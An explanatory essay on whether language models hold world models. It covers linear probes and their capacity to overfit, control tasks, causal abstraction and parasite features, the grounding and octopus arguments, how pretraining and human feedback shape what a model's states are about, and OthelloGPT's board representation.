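A straight line can pass through any two points with different horizontal positions. If each point has two horizontal coordinates instead of one, a plane can pass through any three points whose horizontal positions do not lie in a line. Each extra dimension allows one more point. An activation in the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe with an intercept (a constant added to the weighted sum) has 4,097 adjustable values. The probe can perfectly fit latitudes, latitudes shuffled among the places, telephone numbers, or any other numerical labels on up to 4,097 activations. The only condition is that the activations are in general position, meaning that no accidental alignment makes some of them redundant.

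Beyond that point the fit is no longer perfect, but it can still look good. If the labels are random, an unpenalized probe's average R² on the n activations used to fit it is 4,096/(n − 1). This is 0.82 for 5,000 place names and still 0.10 for all 39,585. For yes-or-no labels, a linear probe can separate half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points without error.

A good fit to the names a probe was trained on is therefore almost no evidence, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes on other names. A probe fitted to shuffled latitudes would fail on those other names.

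But held-out examples do not always expose memorization. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed "control tasks" to measure it. For a probe that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the control task instead assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be in category 7 and "ran" in category 3. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing each word's label, yet it may still do well on new sentences because they contain the same words.

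Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity. If a probe got 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and memorization could explain most of its success. They found that the nonlinear probes then in common use had low selectivity and that linear ones were more selective.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a related control for world models, which is to replace the network's early layers with a random function and check whether a probe on its output can recover the same model. If no probe can, the trained layers have probably transformed the input in some nontrivial way. The untrained copy of Othello-GPT served as this control.

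One could build a control task for geography by moving each country, with its towns, to a random position on the globe. If the activations contained only country labels, a probe would score about as well on this scrambled world as on the real one. A clearly lower score on the scrambled world would be evidence that the activations also reflect the countries' relative positions.

### When the input already contains the whole system

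Suppose a ball rolls along a track and a network receives only the ball's position, once a second. If the last two positions are 3 m and 5 m, the ball is moving at 2 m per second. No single measurement contains the speed, but a probe could compute it from the input with a weighted sum (+1 times the latest position, −1 times the one before), so it would be no surprise to find the speed inside the network too.

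Takens's theorem generalizes this. If a system's state takes n numbers to describe, then 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct that state, up to a smooth and reversible distortion. A swinging pendulum's state is its angle and speed, so n is 2 and five readings of the angle are enough. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network trained to predict the next measurement, whose activations mirror the full system. The mirror image was probably already in the data, even though it would look like an incredible feat of learning.

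The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could read the state from the input. If such a probe succeeds on the activations and fails on the raw measurements, the network has at least put the state into a more accessible form.

Similar arithmetic weakens the evidence for the network that Liu and colleagues call Newtonian, which predicts a planet's next position from the last two. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is nearly proportional to

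next position − 2 × current position + previous position

and force is proportional to acceleration. A network that predicts the next position accurately and keeps its two inputs therefore has everything a linear probe needs to recover the force. The probe's success may say more about the task than about whether the network discovered Newton's law.

### Causal tests with unrestricted mappings

Whether interventions can distinguish a real correspondence from one the experimenter invented depends on how the experimenter chooses the mapping. Interventions seem suited to this because an invented mapping should not change what the network does.

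Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. It requires changes to the network's internal states to have the same effects as matching changes to the algorithm's variables. In a standard example, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For two squares followed by a circle and a star, the answer is no. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the results.

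To test whether the network works this way, the experimenter runs it on two inputs and copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the left verdict from one run into the other. If the two left verdicts differ, the answer should flip. The score is the share of these copies after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The verdict may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then convert the result back. They train the map so that the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible.

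Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect score is available for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could number all the possible inputs | True of text |
| No layer loses any information about the input | Almost certain for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding |
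| In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has enough neurons, in the right order, with a spare one in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Depends on the network |

An activation that preserves every detail of the input uniquely identifies that input. The proof uses this to let the alignment map do all of the algorithm's computation. The map identifies the input from the activation, calculates the value of the algorithm's variable and writes it into a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map only has to choose an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm would give.

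In practice, flexible maps can align an algorithm even with a network that cannot do the task. On the four-object task, a flexible map scored over 80% on a small network with random weights. In another experiment, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm under test checks the order in which the names appear and answers "Juana". Flexible maps scored 100% on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

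With linear maps, the score roughly followed the largest model's ability as it learned. This seems to favour linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify the intuition formally. They call the choice a dilemma because linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps make the test meaningless.

The seriousness of the dilemma depends on how often networks encode information nonlinearly, which is disputed. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols sometimes store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along the same line, and no linear map can separate them. But in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say they know of no pretrained large language model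 in which researchers have found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable.

The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem because the experimenters didn't use the network's predicted moves when they trained each probe to read the tiles. But an alignment map is trained on the same outcome that the test measures.

### Does generalization rescue the causal test?

In the main reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept it. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, since each such map gives the experimenter a way to control the network. But they say a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much. Decades earlier, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough.

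On their view, a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the four-object task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she has only memorized the answers for shapes and faces, she will fail with arrows.

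One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The map scored low when tested on sentences with different names from those in its training sentences, apparently because it had learned about particular names rather than a general feature of the model.

Generalization is a good test, but it comes in degrees. The flexible maps did generalize to new sentences with familiar names, so they would have scored well on held-out data that contained only those names. Geiger and colleagues expect an explanation to generalize when it relies on states that are "native to how the system works", which they consider part of the case for linear maps. They also think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

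The same gap affects theorems on which any successful agent must have an internal model. The best known, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, is often summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Geiger and colleagues point out that such results place no restriction on the mapping between the agent and the model. Such a theorem can therefore establish that a correspondence exists without giving any reason to think the agent represents anything.

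### Who reads the map?

An experimenter who uses a flexible enough alignment map has supplied the network with a reader for its activations. Guest and Martin make a similar complaint about neuroscience in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* Their title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake, even a small one, as an ingredient.

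Guest and Martin mainly criticize the "cognitive map", which neuroscientists use to explain how rats and people find their way. If a rat navigates by means of a map in its hippocampus, something in the rat must find the rat's position on the map, pick out the goal and work out a route. But those are the abilities the map was supposed to explain. Explaining them by an inner map-reader leads to an infinite regress, because the reader would need the same abilities. They conclude that in practice the scientist both makes and reads the map.

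A correlation with the world is not enough to show that something represents the world. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, yet few people would say that the brick represents the weather. A match between two structures is not enough either. People keep knives closer to forks than to bedsheets, and one could perhaps find a similar arrangement in the brain, but this would mean very little by itself.

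The objection is strong against inferring a map from a probe alone. It doesn't rule out inner maps, and Guest and Martin allow researchers to keep the term if they specify the vehicles and the computations that act on them. The regress also stops once the reader is simpler than the ability it helps to explain. The coordinate store for the three towns needs a reader that can subtract, which requires no knowledge of the road.

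Researchers can study this more easily in artificial networks than in brains, because they know every operation that the later layers perform and can search them for a component that uses a given representation. They found such components in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they are attention heads that help the model place line breaks. The studies of Llama-2's map of the world did not identify one, so Guest and Martin's objection applies to that map in full until someone does.

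### Restricting the mapping and requiring use

The objections point to two remedies. One is to restrict the mapping to classes of simple functions, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do. The other is to require the system to exploit the correspondence. For Williams, this means both that later processing is sensitive to the relevant relations and that a better match with the world improves performance.

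A restricted mapping is not enough. The brick's temperature is a simple function of the weather, and a linear probe can read the board from a one-layer Othello network that does not seem to use it. A causal test with an unrestricted mapping is not enough either, as the results with random language models show. It is harder to say whether a linear mapping and a causal test are enough together.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they are not. Suppose a language model writes "are" when a number s in its activations is above zero, and "is" otherwise. Another number, g, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, but no later layer uses g. For both "the man" and "the woman", s is −0.5, so the model correctly continues with "is".

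Now suppose that an experimenter treats the sum g + s as a single feature. Its value is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. To copy the woman's value into the sentence about the man, the experimenter moves the activation along the combined direction, which adds 1 to both numbers:

| | g | s | g + s | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man", before the swap | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| "The woman", source of the swap | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | is |
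| "The man", after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The feature joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, so the swap makes the model appear to use a subject's gender to decide whether the verb should be plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a feature a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can always construct one if both directions exist and the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated groups.

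They found this feature in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. Nobody would believe that the model follows such a rule of grammar. Their second example is more worrying, because other researchers had proposed it as a real mechanism. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent that 7 + 4 requires carrying a one. If it does, copying that signal from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map reliably produced such changes.

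Yet when the experimenters removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions had about the same effect. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not need the feature. The experimenters could also make the same signal shift answers by amounts other than ten, which we would not expect of a real carry signal.

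| Case | Simple mapping | Edits change the output as predicted | Helps in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board in a one-layer Othello network | yes | no | no evidence |
| Name order in a random language model | no | yes | no, the model cannot do the task |
| Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B | yes | yes | no |
| Carry signal in Llama-3.1-8B | yes | yes | apparently not |
| Board in the random-games Othello network | yes | yes | very probably |

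Geometry can help distinguish the last case from the two above it. In genuine subject-verb agreement, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could align the direction that separated singular from plural subjects with the direction that changed the verb. In the parasite features, the two directions were at right angles. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues fitted a direction to read who owned a disc, then used the same direction to change the network's moves. A parasite's two directions might occasionally match by coincidence, but hardly for so many tiles and positions.

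Williams's second condition, success relevance, excludes the parasites that causal sensitivity allows. Linking gender to verb number could not have helped Pythia predict English text, so the link does not explain any success. But success relevance still needs a restriction on the mapping. To check whether a closer match improves performance, an experimenter must first decide which relation among the activations should match the world. If any relation is allowed, Newman's problem returns, because the experimenter can always pick one afterwards for which the match got worse whenever performance did.

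The restriction can also come from the operations that the network itself performs, rather than from linearity. In the earlier example of the review network, someone has scrambled the sentiment signal nonlinearly, and the next layer undoes the scrambling. A linear mapping would miss the signal, even though the network contains the operation that decodes it. In the random language models, only the experimenter's alignment map does the unscrambling.

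## Whether the represented content is the world or only text

Suppose researchers find a simple, structured encoding of countries and capitals in a language model, and show that the model uses it to answer questions. They would still have to say whether the encoding is about Poland and Warsaw, or about the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" and how people use them. Because people mostly write about the world, an encoding that fits the text well will usually fit the world fairly well too.

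Williams takes the example of colour words from a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues. They took language models trained only on text and compared the activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" with the colours' coordinates in a standard system. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. But people may use words for similar colours in similar sentences, so the activations could match the colours only because they match the sentences.

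### The octopus argument

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English, but it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts B off and answers A with messages much like B's. When A mentions coconuts, the octopus can reply sensibly, but it cannot connect the word with the fruit. Bender and Koller think that text-trained language models are in the same position.

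They asked whether such a system understands language. Williams points out that the example raises a similar problem for internal representations, which is the one that matters for world models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière trace it to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Language models also start from text, but they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version the vector grounding problem.

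A little information theory makes the sceptical case more exact. Let W be some fact about the place that an input names, such as its latitude. Let X be the input text and h the resulting activation. Once training is over, W can affect h only through X, and it follows that

I(W; h) ≤ I(X; h)

The activation therefore never carries more information about the world than about the text. If a state were about whatever it carries the most information about, the world could at best equal the text as a candidate for what a language model's states are about.

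But the same inequality holds for vision. A fly affects a frog's brain only through the light that reaches the frog's retina, so the brain state carries at least as much information about the light as about the fly. Few people would conclude that frogs represent only patterns of light. The inequality therefore isn't specific to language models, and it is one more reason to reject "most information" as a theory of content.

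Some philosophers reply to the octopus argument by appealing to how names work. Millière and Buckner describe Mandelkern and Linzen's proposal that a model's words can refer to things through a chain of earlier uses, much as people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. This may show that the word "Warsaw" in a model's answer refers to the city, but it doesn't show that any activation inside the model is about the city, since the word would also refer to the city if it were printed on a page.

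### When Poland's capital moves

Williams argues that the answer depends on the model's task. A match with the world has to help explain the model's success, and the task determines what counts as success.

Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear about it at first, and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that nobody has retrained does the same. If its task is to state facts, it is now wrong. If its task is to predict what people write, it is still right. Extending the example to a time when everyone has heard the news gives three cases:

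| Task | Before the move | After the move, while most people still write "Warsaw" | Once most people write "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the capital | right | wrong | wrong |
| Predict what people write | right | right | wrong |

Only the middle column separates the two tasks. Most facts about geography have no equivalent of that column, because what people usually write about them is true. We therefore can't tell from ordinary test scores which task a model performs.

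Language models are first trained to predict text, but that objective does not completely describe what they do. Millière and Buckner call the assumption that it does the redescription fallacy. The assumption also ignores later stages of training.

### What training rewards

Williams uses Shea's theory that a system's task depends on the outcomes that caused its behaviour to persist. On this theory, a language model's task depends on what each stage of training rewarded.

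In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it gave the actual next one a probability of q, its penalty is −log₂ q bits. Now suppose that 80% of the sentences in a training set that name Australia's capital say "Sydney" and 20% say "Canberra", with nothing in the context to show which is coming. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of q and "Canberra" 1 − q has an average penalty of

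−0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.72 bits. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 99% would have an average penalty of 5.32 bits, so training would push it towards the common mistake. Pretraining favours true answers only when they are also likely text.

Many models then go through further training on human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its ratings are used to adjust the language model. Reviewers who know that Canberra is the capital will prefer that answer, however rare it is in the original training text. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, while a purely pretrained model has the task of predicting text. On this view, the unretrained model that still says "Warsaw" would be mistaken if its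 task were to give true answers, but not if its task were to predict text.

A model's overall task does not settle what each of its internal states is about. Williams imagines a purely pretrained model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth, in which case a representation of the world would be helping it predict text. Or it might go straight from the words in the passage to the likely next word, without representing the actual capitals.

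Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that human feedback can give a model's states content about the world. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that the central one here is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. On their view, this connection requires a state to carry information about the thing and to have been selected for doing so. Text can supply the information indirectly, and feedback can provide the selection when states survive further training because they help the model give accurate answers.

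This account implies that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and that having one doesn't guarantee that it does. A model trained on images might represent only patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, add that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states are about if a separate system carries out the movements. They see more promise in newer robot models that learn from images, language and movement together, because training then favours states that help actions succeed in the world.

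### Does human feedback really select for truth?

One problem is that reviewers reward answers that seem true to them. If Poland moved its capital, a reviewer who hadn't heard about it would still prefer "Warsaw". The network that predicts reviewers' preferences is even further from the facts. So perhaps feedback only selects for states that help the model win approval.

Defenders can reply that selection often works through an imperfect sign, as it did with the specks that frogs snap at. Training could likewise select for accuracy through approval. However, the same reply applies to pretraining. Writers put "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is" largely because Warsaw is the capital, so that fact helps explain why the model learned the answer.

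Pretraining and human feedback differ most clearly when the truth differs from what people usually write. Pretraining penalizes a true answer whenever most writers are wrong, even if the model's developers know the right answer. A reviewer who looks up the answer can reward it. Whether feedback selects for accuracy depends partly on how carefully reviewers check, so the contrast between the two stages is less sharp than it may seem.

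Another problem is that the relevant states may already exist before any feedback. Further training might leave a model's encoding of capitals untouched and only change how later layers use it. There is some evidence that such training changes a network's early layers least. A state that survives because training never affected it has not been selected for accuracy. Researchers could test for this by corrupting the encoding before the feedback stage and seeing whether the training repairs it.

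*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière insist, it is not meant as evidence of understanding. Grounding can still help us decide what counts as an error. If Poland moved its capital, a network state about the capital itself would need correcting, but a state about what people write would not.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, asks why the internal states of simple industrial controllers wouldn't have content too, since engineers also tune these controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these states have content, but then having content about the world would be a modest achievement, because even very simple machines would have it.

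The choice between the world and text may also be too narrow. In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might track features of the world that people have no concept for. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue more generally that what a system represents depends on its inputs, goals and other constraints. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. A language model might track something like "city whose name journalists use to mean a government", which differs slightly from being a capital but is more than a fact about words.

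### Do language models only model their corpus?

Klein holds that language models model their corpus, the text they were trained on. Klein contrasts the corpus with the human abilities that produced it, while the similar-sounding octopus argument contrasts text with the world.

In many language models, a word can affect the processing of later words but not of earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". The word "fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but the model's activations at that word are practically the same in both, because the sentences don't differ until later. Klein infers that such models probably don't build the branching sentence structures that people use. Klein admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because the activations at later words could in principle store the whole structure.

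Klein suggests, more speculatively, that a model works out which states some simple machine would pass through while producing the text. The model doesn't have to run that machine one step at a time. Suppose a machine goes into state A whenever it reads a 0 and state B whenever it reads a 1. Running it on a thousand symbols takes a thousand steps, but replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B gives all its states at once. Indefinitely many machines could produce any finite collection of text, and none of them needs to resemble a human writer.

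Even if Klein is right that models process language differently from people, their states could still be about things in the world, such as cities. Klein separates what a system represents from the format it uses, and suggests that transformers make up for their plain formats with rich content.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion by arguing that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone tries to use it in Brussels. Companies build language models from text and tune them to produce suitable text, so Ruyant concludes that the models represent a class of appropriate text, and that treating a chatbot's answers as direct statements about the world is a misuse of it.

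Ruyant also points out that some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these fragments do not stand for parts of anything in the world. This is a reasonable point about a model's inputs and outputs, but a much weaker one about the activations that researchers probe, because the network may already have combined the fragments by then. The appeal to norms also seems to support both sides. If a company trains its chatbot to be factually accurate and people routinely check its answers against the facts, the norms of use are partly about the world.

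### Who decides whether an answer is correct?

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that looking inside a model cannot settle such questions. The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and on Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. A machine can produce outputs that fit the rules of addition without following those rules, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can hold the participants to it. Fenoglio concludes that when people talk to language models, the people supply all the standards of correctness.

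In the example of Poland's capital, "Warsaw" can be a wrong answer in a geography quiz and a good prediction of text because the people using the answer apply different standards. Human reviewers also set the standards used in training, which counts against the idea that training history gives a model standards of its own.

This is a plausible account of assertion but a less convincing one of representation in general. Rats don't give each other reasons, but their place cells seem to represent where they are. If a rat's brain can misrepresent its position without any social practice, we need a further argument for why a network's internal state cannot do the same. Fenoglio's criterion also concerns a system's position in a practice, so by design no evidence about the system's behaviour could satisfy it. The criterion is therefore little help to a researcher who wants to know which state to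 edit after the capital moves.

### Is Othello different?

In Othello, the rules determine the board from the moves. The board therefore can't change while the record of moves stays the same, unlike Poland's capital, which could change while the text about it stayed the same. A program generated the random games used to train the network, so there were no physical discs for the network to represent incorrectly. "The board" here means only a state of the game as defined by its rules.

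The championship games are slightly different because people played them. Suppose a player puts a disc on D3 and the record-keeper writes C4 by mistake. A network that reads the record will represent a disc on C4, although that tile is still empty. This is an error if the network's state is about the physical board, but not if it is about the board that the recorded moves determine. Training rewarded the network for predicting the record, which favours the second interpretation.

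Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept that prediction alone can be enough for referential grounding in formal domains such as board games. Tracking the board helps a network predict the next move, so training can select internal states for tracking it. But the network only had to predict moves, so its states may be about which moves are legal rather than about the board itself.

The evidence favours the view that OthelloGPT represents the board rather than only text, at least for individual tiles. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses that record to find the legal moves. Suppose the network represents E6 as "yours", meaning that the opponent has a disc there. The player to move can play D6 if it is empty and they hold F6, or F6 if it is empty and they hold D6. The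 same state for E6 contributes to different legal moves, so its content can't simply be that D6 is legal or that F6 is legal. Editing tile states changes the predicted moves to suit the altered board, which fits this reading.

A sceptic who said that the state is about a long list of conditions, such as "D6 is legal if it is empty and F6 is mine", would have little left to dispute. A complete list would include every effect that an opposing disc on E6 has on the legal moves.

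Researchers could better separate the two readings by testing how accurately a network's states represent discs whose colour can no longer affect which moves are legal. Once there are no empty tiles in a disc's row, column or diagonals, its colour can never change again and matters only for the final score. If the network's states are about the board only so far as it affects legal moves, they might be less accurate for these discs than for others at the same stage of the game.

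Researchers could also train the network further on questions that depend on the board but not on legal moves. Vafa and colleagues did this with questions such as whether Black has more discs along the edges or in the top half of the board. The kinds of network that were better at generalizing according to the true board also tended to learn these tasks better. This method tests whether a network can use more information about the board than which moves are legal, though it doesn't reveal the content of any particular state.

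### Why format can't settle the question

If Poland moved its capital, a model that wasn't retrained would not change internally, and a linear probe that could read the capital from its activations before the move would still give the same answer. The state the probe finds could be about the capital, in which case it would now be wrong, or about what people write, in which case it would still be right. Both interpretations fit the same format, so measuring the format can't show which is correct. Finding a map-like shape doesn't help either, because patterns in text can produce such shapes.

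The most useful evidence comes from cases where the world and the text differ. Williams proposes an experiment that uses such cases to compare the effects of fitting a model's activations to real capitals and to common word pairs. The experiment has to measure performance on the task the model was trained for, which for a purely pretrained model is predicting text. Chen and colleagues instead scored such models on whether they named the right country, so their results don't directly test success at that task.

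Researchers could also edit a model's encoding of Poland's capital from Warsaw to Kraków and then ask the model a wide range of questions. If the encoding is about the capital, the model should now place the parliament and the embassies in Kraków but still complete "the Warsaw" with "Pact" in a passage about the Cold War. If it is about which words go together, the changes in the model's answers should depend more on how often each phrase appears in text.

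A cleaner test would use an invented country, so that researchers control both the facts and the text. They could train a network on reports by several narrators, some of whom are consistently wrong about certain towns. If, during a passage by one of these narrators, an internal state matched a town's true location while the network correctly predicted that the narrator would give the wrong one, the state would not simply be tracking the next words. If changing that state also appropriately changed the network's predictions for each of the other narrators, there would be good reason to say that the network was using a representation of the town to predict text.
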